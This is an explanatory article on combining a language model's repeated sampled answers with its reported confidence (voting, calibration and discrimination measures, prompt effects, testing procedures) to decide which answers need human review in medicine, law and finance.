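# Using a language model's reported confidence to choose among its sampled answers in medicine, law and finance

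## What is being chosen, and what confidence means

A language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. If a user asks it the same question ten times, it may give the same answer every time, or one answer seven times and another three times. The user can also ask it each time how likely its answer is to be correct, and it will give a figure such as 90%. The answers from these repeated runs are its *sampled answers*, and the figure it gives for each is its *reported confidence*. The user can combine the two to get a better answer than a single run would give, and to find the answers that a person should check before anyone acts on them.

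Medicine, law and finance are demanding settings for this method because many uses there are high-stakes, meaning that errors are harmful, hard to reverse or hard to notice, and a named person answers for the result. A wrong drug dose can do harm within hours. A missed filing deadline may end a claim permanently, and a misread clause in a loan agreement can go unnoticed for years until the borrower defaults. A clinician, lawyer or credit officer has to accept responsibility before anyone uses the output, a step known as *sign-off*. A confidence figure matters most for errors that are hard to notice, because people can find obvious errors without it.

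### Why the answers differ

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how a setting called temperature governs this draw: at zero the software should always take the most probable token, and above zero it sometimes takes a less probable one. A difference of one token near the start can change the rest of the text, so two runs may reason differently and reach different answers.

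Even with the temperature set to zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Commercial servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores from one run to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several models, processors and batch sizes and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also change the model behind a product name without announcing it. A single answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers,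 and a hospital that runs each question once does not see the others.

### The majority vote

The simplest way to use several answers is to count how often each occurs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Henry, who cycles 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The distance between the stops is 25 miles. PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, gave 40 when it took the most probable token at every step, because its working left out the last 15 miles. Two runs with random sampling both reached 25, by different reasoning.

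Suppose five runs give 25, 25, 40, 25 and 35. A *majority vote*, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer, here 25. Despite the name, that answer need not have more than half the votes. The *agreement* is the share of runs that give a particular answer, here 60% for 25.

Voting works because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If each run has a better than even chance of being correct, the vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of runs grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even a 30% chance can be enough if the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer then gets more votes than any single wrong one. But if half of all runs make the same mistake, the vote settles on that mistake, and more runs make that outcome more certain. Voting can also take many runs to become reliable. *Confidence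 Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, a plain vote needs 40 runs to be right 90% of the time.

Voting has two further limits. A vote can only return an answer that some run produced. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three open reasoning models on competition mathematics and found that the absence of correct answers among the samples limited what any selection method could achieve. Someone also has to decide when two answers count as the same. That is easy for a dose in milligrams or a yes-or-no question about a contract, but much harder for a legal memorandum, where two drafts may reach the same conclusion on different grounds.

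Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples per question. They advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, which captured most of the benefit. Stronger models have less room to improve. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on the MATH-500 problem set with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many tokens. That study was small, its questions were easy, and it had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

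Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed for that ceiling by measuring the gain from voting as a share of the room for improvement. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one still closed about a quarter of the remaining gap, both for models that write out long reasoning before they answer and for models that do not.

The same study gives a reason for caution about agreement, though. Althoubi tested models with reasoning switched on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 0.38 with reasoning off to 0.51 with it on, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Reasoning also made errors rarer, which roughly offset the harm to overall accuracy. A reviewer who sees eight matching answers may still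 be seeing the same error repeated. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also warns that extra votes from correlated samples can end in "a confident shared error".

Average accuracy can hide the questions on which voting does harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, yet on 56.6% of the questions it made a correct result less likely than drawing a single answer. Large gains on a minority of questions raised the average. The model was weak for the task (guessing among four options gives 25%), so the 56.6% figure is weak evidence about stronger models. But voting would lower any model's chance of a correct result on questions where its most frequent answer is wrong.

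### Three uses of a confidence figure

Counting treats every run alike. Reported confidence adds a number to each, and people can put that number to three different uses. Take Henry's five answers again, with invented figures attached:

| Answer | Reported confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 70% |
| 25 | 75% |
| 40 | 95% |
| 25 | 70% |
| 35 | 60% |

One way to use the confidence figures is to pick the answer with the highest one. Here that gives 40, which is wrong. Another way is to hold a *weighted vote*, in which each answer counts in proportion to its figure. Here 25 wins with 215 points, against 95 for 40 and 60 for 35. Picking the highest figure is more fragile because one wrong answer with a high figure can decide the result, whereas in a weighted vote the other runs can outweigh it.

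The remaining use of reported confidence is to decide which answers a person should check. A firm sets a *review threshold*, say 80%, and sends any answer below it to a reviewer. If the firm averages the winning answer's three confidence figures, it gets about 72%, so Henry's question goes to a reviewer.

These uses require different things of the figure. Picking and weighting compare answers to one question, so they only need the correct answer to Henry's problem to have a higher figure than the wrong ones. Answers marked 95% don't have to be right 95% of the time. Sorting work for review compares Henry's question with the others in the day's pile, so the figure has to be higher on the questions the model gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. A figure that meets this requirement may still be no help in choosing between 25 and 40.

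### Calibration and discrimination

A weather forecaster is well *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each made with confidence 0.6, of which sixty should be correct.

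*Discrimination* is separate from calibration and measures how well reported confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, or wet days above dry ones. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster says "30%" every morning. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use them to decide when to carry an umbrella. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a system that guesses at random between two answers and reports 50% each time. Another forecaster, who says "90%" before every wet day and "80%" before every dry one, is badly calibrated, but anyone who has learned his habit can tell from his forecasts which days will be wet.

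Researchers usually summarize each property with one number. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and how often the predicted event happens, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE of zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 60 days and a 60% chance on another 40. It rains on 45 of the 90% days, which is 75% of them, and on 22 of the 60% days, which is 55%. The gaps are 15 points and 5 points, and weighting them by the number of days gives an ECE of 11 points, or 0.11.

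The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For rain forecasts, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The forecaster in the last paragraph scores about 0.61, so her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones only a little better than chance.

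A firm that uses a confidence threshold for review needs calibration if it takes 90% confidence to mean one error in ten answers. If it instead checks past answers and sets the threshold where the error rate became tolerable, discrimination is enough, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

Neither number, as researchers usually compute it, tests whether a confidence score can help choose between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated and would sort a review pile very well, but they are useless for picking or weighting answers, because all the answers to any one question have the same score. Picking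 and weighting depend on *within-question discrimination*, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

Measurements also show the gap between the two kinds of test. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence methods on nine models, the method with the lowest calibration error was the least useful in a weighted vote. It needed 10% fewer samples to match a plain vote, while the method with the best within-question discrimination needed 46% fewer. Bahuguna found a similar split in a score computed from the probability of the answer letter. Over the whole benchmark, high scores were about six percentage points more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, the difference was slightly negative and could have been zero. That result comes from one small model and uses token probabilities instead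 of stated confidence. Still, if a vendor reports a good AUROC over thousands of mixed questions, the score may help with review, but the vendor has not yet shown that it can choose among answers to the same question.

### Early work, 2022 and 2023

Most of these ideas come from a few papers on models that have since been replaced, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the majority vote in March 2022, also noticed that accuracy rose with agreement and proposed low agreement as a warning sign. Two months later Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own arithmetic answers, each labelled with how often the model got that kind of question right. It learned to state confidences that stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of question. Kadavath, Conerly and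 colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score called P(True). For their largest model, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the scores were poorly calibrated and clustered around 50%.

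By 2023 chat models were in wide use, and their makers often withheld token probabilities, so asking a model to state its confidence as a number became attractive. Tian and colleagues found that the stated number was often better calibrated than a probability estimated from ten repeated answers. Using the stated number instead cut GPT-4's calibration error on trivia questions from 0.078 to 0.024. On questions built around common misconceptions, the error fell only from 0.445 to 0.350, which is still very large. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models and found broad overconfidence. The stated figures were mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, while accuracy was much lower. The two findings are compatible, since a stated figure can be better calibrated than an estimate from repeated answers and still be far too high.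 Xiong and colleagues also tried different prompts and ways of combining several answers. Some reduced the overconfidence, but none was consistently best, and all performed poorly on tasks that require professional knowledge, such as law.

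## Getting a confidence figure from the model

The several ways to ask a model how sure it is differ in how much they cost to run and in the number they produce. The illustrative prompts below all use the same question. A credit officer wants to know how many days a borrower has to pay a missed interest instalment before the lender can demand the whole loan back. The prompt includes the loan agreement and four possible answers: A (5 days), B (10 days), C (30 days) and D (the agreement does not say).

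### Asking for a number or a word

The cheapest method is to request the figure together with the answer:

> Answer the question. Then, on a new line, give the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

Asking for a confidence figure in the same call as the answer works through any interface that returns text, and ten sampled answers with ten figures take ten calls. The figure should come after the answer. Each token depends only on the text before it, so a figure written first cannot depend on whether that run goes on to choose B or C. Such a figure describes the question more than the answer, which may be enough for sorting work for review but is little help in choosing among the answers.

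The model generates its confidence figure as text, and it is more likely to write some numbers than others. A contributor to *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists "favorite numbers" among the reasons to distrust a written score. That would explain the multiples of five that Xiong and colleagues found. If nearly every run reports 90% or 95%, weighting the votes by confidence will almost always select the same answer as simply counting them.

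The user can also ask afterwards, in a second call:

> How likely is it that the answer above is correct? Reply only with a whole number from 0 to 100.

Asking for the confidence figure in a second call means that ten sampled answers take twenty calls, and each second call has to include the loan agreement again. But the request for a figure cannot influence the answer, because the model has already written it. A firm can also add figures to answers it collected earlier for another purpose.

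Either prompt can ask for a word instead of a number:

> How confident are you that the answer is correct? Choose one: very low, low, somewhat low, medium, somewhat high, high, very high.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) maps these seven classes to 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The user chooses the mapping. "High" becomes 83% because the researchers spaced the classes evenly, and nobody had checked that answers marked "high" were right 83% of the time. "Very high" becomes certainty, so even one wrong answer in that class counts as overconfidence. A different mapping that kept the classes in order would change the calibration error but not the ranking of answers. With only seven classes, many of the ten answers will tie.

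### Asking about listed or proposed answers

When the possible answers are known in advance, the user can ask about all of them:

> Give the probability that each of A, B, C and D is correct. The four numbers must add up to 100.

One call then shows whether there is a close runner-up. If the model replies with 55 for B and 40 for C, instead of only "B, 55%", the credit officer knows which two readings of the clause to compare.

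Replies that give a probability for every option need some cleaning. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, asked GPT-6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model, and two small models for an answer and a probability for every option. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. When a model chose one option but gave another a higher probability, they scored the chosen option. Scoring the option with the highest probability instead could give a different accuracy from the same replies.

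P(True), the method that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, asks about one proposed answer at a time:

> Proposed answer: B, 10 days. Is the proposed answer true or false?

The original form uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True", so it requires an interface that returns token probabilities. The stated form works with any text interface, because the user asks the model for the chance that the proposed answer is true, as a number from 0 to 100. This is similar to asking the model for a confidence figure after it has answered, except that the proposed answer can come from anywhere, including another model or a junior colleague.

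P(True) can require few extra calls when the sampled answers repeat. If ten runs give B seven times, C twice and A once, three more calls are enough to score every distinct answer. All seven Bs then get the same score, even if one run reached B by citing the right clause and another by misreading it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the original form of P(True) with a stated percentage on six open models in ordinary chat use. P(True) had the lower calibration error on all six, from 0.11 to 0.65, compared with 0.41 to 0.71 for the percentage. These errors are larger than those in most studies because the researchers asked about all four options of each question, three of them wrong, so a model that reports high confidence in whatever it is shown does very badly.

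The last kind of self-report avoids numbers in the reply altogether and sets a scoring rule:

> A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 points, and PASS earns 0. Reply with A, B, C, D or PASS.

Suppose the prompt tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.8. With a penalty of *k* points, the break-even probability is *k*/(*k* + 1), so a penalty of 1 sets it at 50% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Each reply shows only whether the model chose to answer at that penalty, so getting a rough confidence figure requires repeating the question with several penalties. With three penalties, ten samples require thirty calls.

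The method also assumes that the model applies the rule. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kalai and others on how training favours answering over admitting ignorance, so a model may pass too rarely. A user can check this by counting passes at each penalty. If the count does not rise with the penalty, the replies are a poor measure of the model's confidence.

### Signals that are not self-reports

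Measuring token-probability confidence doesn't require asking the model how confident it is. When the model answers with a letter, the software records the probability the model assigned to that letter. There are two common ways to calculate the score. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to B, 0.10 to the other three letters combined, and the remaining 0.60 to words such as "The" that could open a sentence. The raw score for B is 0.30. The normalized score is 0.30 divided by the total for the four letters, 0.40, which gives 0.75.

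Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated both the raw and the normalized score for 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The calibration errors of the two scores differed by 0.149 on average. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B on a test of sentiment in film reviews, where the error was 0.891 with the raw score and 0.066 with the normalized one. A report of "token-probability calibration" therefore means very little unless it gives the formula for the score.

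Agreement, the share of runs that give the same answer, can be computed from the sampled answers alone. With ten runs it moves in steps of ten percentage points. Weighting votes by agreement cannot improve on a majority vote, because the most frequent answer always wins. If B has seven runs out of ten and each counts for 0.7, B scores 4.9, while C with two runs at 0.2 scores 0.4. Agreement is therefore useful only for deciding what to review.

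| Method | Calls for ten sampled answers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number or word given with the answer | 10 | Text |
| Number or word asked for afterwards | 20 | Text |
| Probability for every option | 10 | Text, with options fixed in advance |
| P(True), original form | 10, plus 1 for each distinct answer | Token probabilities |
| P(True), stated form | 10, plus 1 for each distinct answer | Text |
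| Answer or pass | 10 for each penalty | Text |
| Token-probability confidence | 10 | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | 10 | Text |

### Models that return probabilities without writing text

In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text at all. Its founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, named the type after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Others call these systems decision models. A developer sends a document and one or more questions with their permitted answers, and the model scores all the answers in parallel instead of producing tokens in sequence. For the loan question, the request might be:

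> Type: choice. Question: How many days does the borrower have to pay a missed interest instalment? Options: 5 days; 10 days; 30 days; not stated.

Thoughtworks' *Evaluating decision models for document categorization* gives an example from Laya, an open model of the same type. Given a legal document to classify into one of four fields, Laya returned 0.826 for law, 0.122 for finance, 0.032 for technology and 0.021 for medicine.

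OpenAI soon followed with its Decisions API, an interface that other programs can call. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), the company opened a limited preview on 29 September and a public beta on 6 October. OpenAI's changelog lists general availability on 22 October, with GPT-6 Luna as the model. The API accepts three types of question. A *predicate* returns the probability that a statement is true, a *choice* picks one of the listed options, and a *score* places the input on an ordered scale. One request can hold up to 400 questions. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens, against $0.042 for Jev, and neither company charges for output.

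A chat model writes its confidence as text, such as "90", but it could also write "fairly sure" or nothing usable. A decision model computes a probability for every option, so there is no reply to parse and no answer outside the list. These probabilities are similar to normalized token-probability scores, though Almeida says that TypeSafe trained Jev specifically to give calibrated probabilities. However, a decision model gives no reasons, so a credit officer who sees 0.83 for "10 days" does not learn which clause that answer came from.

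Almeida's claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is true only in the sense that Jev can't invent an option. It can still give a high probability to a wrong one, and it has to spread its probabilities over whatever options the developer supplied. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore recommends including a fallback such as "other". The article also describes a customer complaint for which the API gave the billing department a probability of 0.95 and reported a separate confidence score of 0.93. A firm that sets a review threshold has to specify which number the threshold applies to.

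The developers' calibration claims need checking on the firm's own work. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. If two companies receive very different proportions of spam, Jev will still give the same email the same probability at both, and that probability can't match the frequencies at both. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort customer messages into 77 categories. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Higher probabilities still went with higher accuracy. On rheumatology questions, Madrid-García and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities had no practical calibration advantage over those GPT-6 Sol wrote out when asked.

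Decision models also have limits that matter for long professional documents. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* reports TypeSafe's own warnings that Jev 1.13 does not count reliably, loses accuracy on questions that need several steps of inference, and drifts as irrelevant material accumulates. Such a model is poorly suited to working out the grace period in a loan agreement when it depends on a definition forty pages earlier and an amendment at the back.

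A decision model could still help with sampled answers. The firm would have a chat model write ten answers, list the distinct ones as options, and ask the decision model for a probability for each. These probabilities would come from a second model, however, so evidence about the chat model's reported confidence would not apply to them.

### How far the prompt moves the figure

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested how stable these signals are when the prompt's wording changes. Their main results on confidence come from five open chat models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each model on five benchmarks under five versions of the prompt, with 500 questions for each combination. The versions paraphrased the instructions, reordered them, added three worked examples, changed the output format, or reframed the task.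 In a follow-up call, they asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct, as a decimal between 0 and 1.

The clearest result came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard ten-option questions, on which the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token-probability confidence on the same questions, so the token probabilities reflected some of the difficulty that the stated figures did not. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models remained overconfident, and the result changed by less than 10 points for four of them. On the four easier benchmarks, the stated figures were sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities and sometimes worse.

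A model that is right 90% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 10 points, so it cannot have a gap of 60. These gap sizes therefore do not carry over to frontier models.

The same audit also found that some replies contained no usable figure. With the paraphrased prompt, the software could extract a number from 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on film reviews, 0.6% on news topics and 4.6% on a test of logical inference. With three of the other prompts, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%. Averaging over prompts would have given a rate of 60% to 70% and hidden that one wording had failed almost completely.

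Extracting the answer can go wrong too. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scoring software read only the first character of each reply. When one prompt asked the models to reason first, many replies opened with a word such as "The", and average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "final answer" raised the measured accuracy to 76%. A confidence score tested against the first set of results would have looked far worse than it was, because most of the answers marked wrong were correct.

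### Whose answer the model is judging

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's reported confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). The researchers showed six open models a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, together with one of its four options. The same option appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had already given it, or in the user's message. The researchers then asked for confidence by three methods and repeated this for all four options.

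All six models reported higher confidence, by every method, when the answer appeared to be their own. The table shows the average increase from the user's message to the assistant's:

| Method | Rise in confidence | Rise in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), from token probabilities | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Seven verbal classes | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

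Individual models varied widely around these averages. For the stated percentage, the rise was 35.4 points in the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and only 1.5 points in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A firm can't assume it knows how strong the bias is in its own model, but it can run the same comparison in an afternoon on a few hundred questions with known answers.

The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's own when asking the model for its confidence. This requires a second call but no retraining. It reduces overconfidence, but it may not help a firm choose among sampled answers, because lowering every figure by 18 points leaves their order unchanged. The experiment measured calibration and did not test whether the new framing better separates right answers from wrong ones.

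The result also affects how a firm sets up the follow-up call that asks the model for its confidence. The answer appears in the assistant's message if the firm asks in the same conversation, but in the user's message if the firm pastes it into a new one. Figures from the two setups are not comparable, so the firm should use the same setup for every sampled answer.

### What to fix before testing

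A test of confidence figures applies only to the exact procedure tested, so the firm should settle the procedure before testing and record it in writing. The record should include the full prompt, with any worked examples, and the order in which the model gives its reasoning, answer and confidence figure. It should also state whether the model gives the figure in the same reply as the answer, later in the same conversation or in a new conversation.

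The record should also state the confidence scale. A reply of "1" means certainty on a scale from 0 to 1 but almost no confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and software that accepts both will sometimes confuse them. The record should include the mapping to numbers if the model reports confidence in words, and the formula if confidence is calculated from token probabilities.

Identifying the model requires its version and access route as well as its product name, because the same name can cover different configurations. According to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, OpenAI retuned Luna for speed in the Decisions API, so results from that interface may not hold for Luna as a chat model. Islam recorded Jev's dated version, jev-1.13-20260917, and Madrid-García and colleagues reported versions, access routes and dates along with the requests and responses.

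Finally, the firm should choose a rule for replies without a readable confidence figure before it sees any results. It could ask the model once more and, if that fails, send the answer to a reviewer. Dropping these replies hides failures that will also occur in daily work, and replacing them with a default such as 50% adds figures the model never gave. Whatever the rule, the firm should report the share of unreadable replies for each prompt and each type of question.

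## Testing whether confidence tracks correctness

Once a firm has settled how it will ask for confidence, it can test the figures on its own work. It needs a sample of questions with known answers, and the test runs as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from the real task, and have qualified people write the correct answer to each before they see the model's.
2. Run the recorded prompt on the recorded model version, and keep every answer with its confidence figure.
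3. Mark each answer right or wrong without looking at the figure.
4. Calculate accuracy and the measures described below.
5. Repeat the calculation for each important type of question.

A public benchmark can't replace testing a model on one's own cases. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for answers and confidence figures on three tests. GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.026 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.585 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It got 91% of the MedQA questions right and 12% of the SimpleQA questions. A vendor could truthfully advertise either calibration figure, but a hospital couldn't use either to predict how well calibrated the model would be on its own referral letters.

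The second step matters because small changes in wording can change the reported confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and asked two recent models for their confidence in it, using different wordings of the same question. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the wording alone moved the reported confidence across a threshold of 0.8.

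### The formulas

Suppose the sample has *N* answers. Answer *i* has confidence *p*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate ECE, the firm sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Group *k* has *n*ₖ answers, with average confidence *c*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ:

> ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

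The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

> Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer has a squared difference of 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.81, so lower scores are better. Siegert (2013) explains in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their honest best estimate.

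In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Take a group in which every answer has confidence *c* and a share *a* of the answers are right. The group's average score is *a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*², which rearranges to (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the uncertainty that remains within the group, and it is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Averaging over the groups, with *A* as the accuracy of the whole sample, gives:

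> Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
>
> reliability = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²
>
> resolution = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*a*ₖ − *A*)²
>
> uncertainty = *A*(1 − *A*)

Despite its name, *reliability* is a penalty for miscalibration, so a low value is good. *Resolution* is high when accuracy differs a lot between the groups, meaning the confidence figures separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the model is right. The split is exact if all answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise.

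AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. If there are *R* right answers and *E* wrong ones, and the right answer has the higher confidence in *W* of the pairs and the same confidence in *T* of them, then:

> AUROC = (*W* + ½*T*) / (*R* × *E*)

To measure within-question discrimination, the firm counts only pairs of answers to the same question. AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to compare stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, with agreement, which changes in coarse steps.

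Finally, the curve of error rate against coverage has one point for each possible review threshold *t*:

> coverage = share of all answers with confidence of at least *t*
>
> error rate = share of those answers that are wrong

A firm can use this curve to choose a threshold, because it shows what share of the released answers are wrong at a given coverage, such as 70%. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better, but this area averages over every threshold and a firm uses only one.

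### Two signals on the same hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the firm has two confidence signals for those answers. The first is 0.80 for every answer. The second is 0.99 for 70 answers, of which 69 are right, and 0.90 for the other 30, of which 11 are right.

Signal one has an ECE of zero, because its only group has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.80. For signal two, the gap is less than half a point in the first group and 53 points in the second:

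> ECE = 0.70 × |0.986 − 0.99| + 0.30 × |0.367 − 0.90| ≈ 0.16

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, and counts a tie as half. Under signal one every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5. Under signal two the right answer has the higher figure in 69 × 19 = 1,311 pairs and 278 pairs tie, so AUROC is (1,311 + 139) / 1,600, or about 0.91.

| Measure | Signal one | Signal two |
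|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.163 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.906 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.085 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.080 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| Errors left if a person checks 30 answers | 14 on average | 1 |

Signal two is far more useful to a reviewer who has time to check only 30 answers. The 30 answers marked 0.90 include 19 of the 20 errors. With signal one, the reviewer can only pick 30 answers at random and will see about six errors.

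Signal two has a slightly worse Brier score and fails Siegert's rule of thumb that a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability penalty. But the firm can remove that penalty by replacing 0.90 with 0.37 and 0.99 with 0.986, the accuracies it observed, which lowers the Brier score on this sample to 0.080. Relabelling would not help signal one, because it has no resolution. The three parts of the score are therefore worth reporting as well as the total.

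Signal two is dangerous if the firm takes it at face value. With a review threshold of 0.80, all 100 answers go out without review, including the 20 wrong ones. The threshold has to lie between 0.90 and 0.99, and the firm can learn that only from the labelled sample.

### Rare, very confident errors

ECE gives a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy the same weight at every confidence level. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) object in *Beyond ECE* that the same gap matters much more near certainty. A model that states 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time makes twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies, while a model that states 55% and is right 50% of the time makes only a ninth more.

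They also prove that ECE can be tiny even when a model gives a wrong answer confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, a model that states 99.999% for each of 100 answers and gets 99 right has an ECE just under 0.01, although it is wrong a thousand times as often as its stated confidence implies. Their alternative measure adds up 1 / (1 − *p*ᵢ) over the wrong answers and divides by *N*. It equals 1 for a calibrated model, 1,000 in this example and 2.9 for signal two. However, a single wrong answer given exactly 100% confidence makes the measure infinite, and models do sometimes state 100%.

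Wu and colleagues found the problem in real results. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and almost the same area under the error curve, but more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. Their score, which doesn't cap the penalty for a confident error, was −2.97 for Llama and −1.26 for Mistral. A firm can detect much of this problem without a new measure by reading every wrong answer with confidence above the threshold it is likely to use.

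Calibration error doesn't measure accuracy. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### The Qwen2.5 audit

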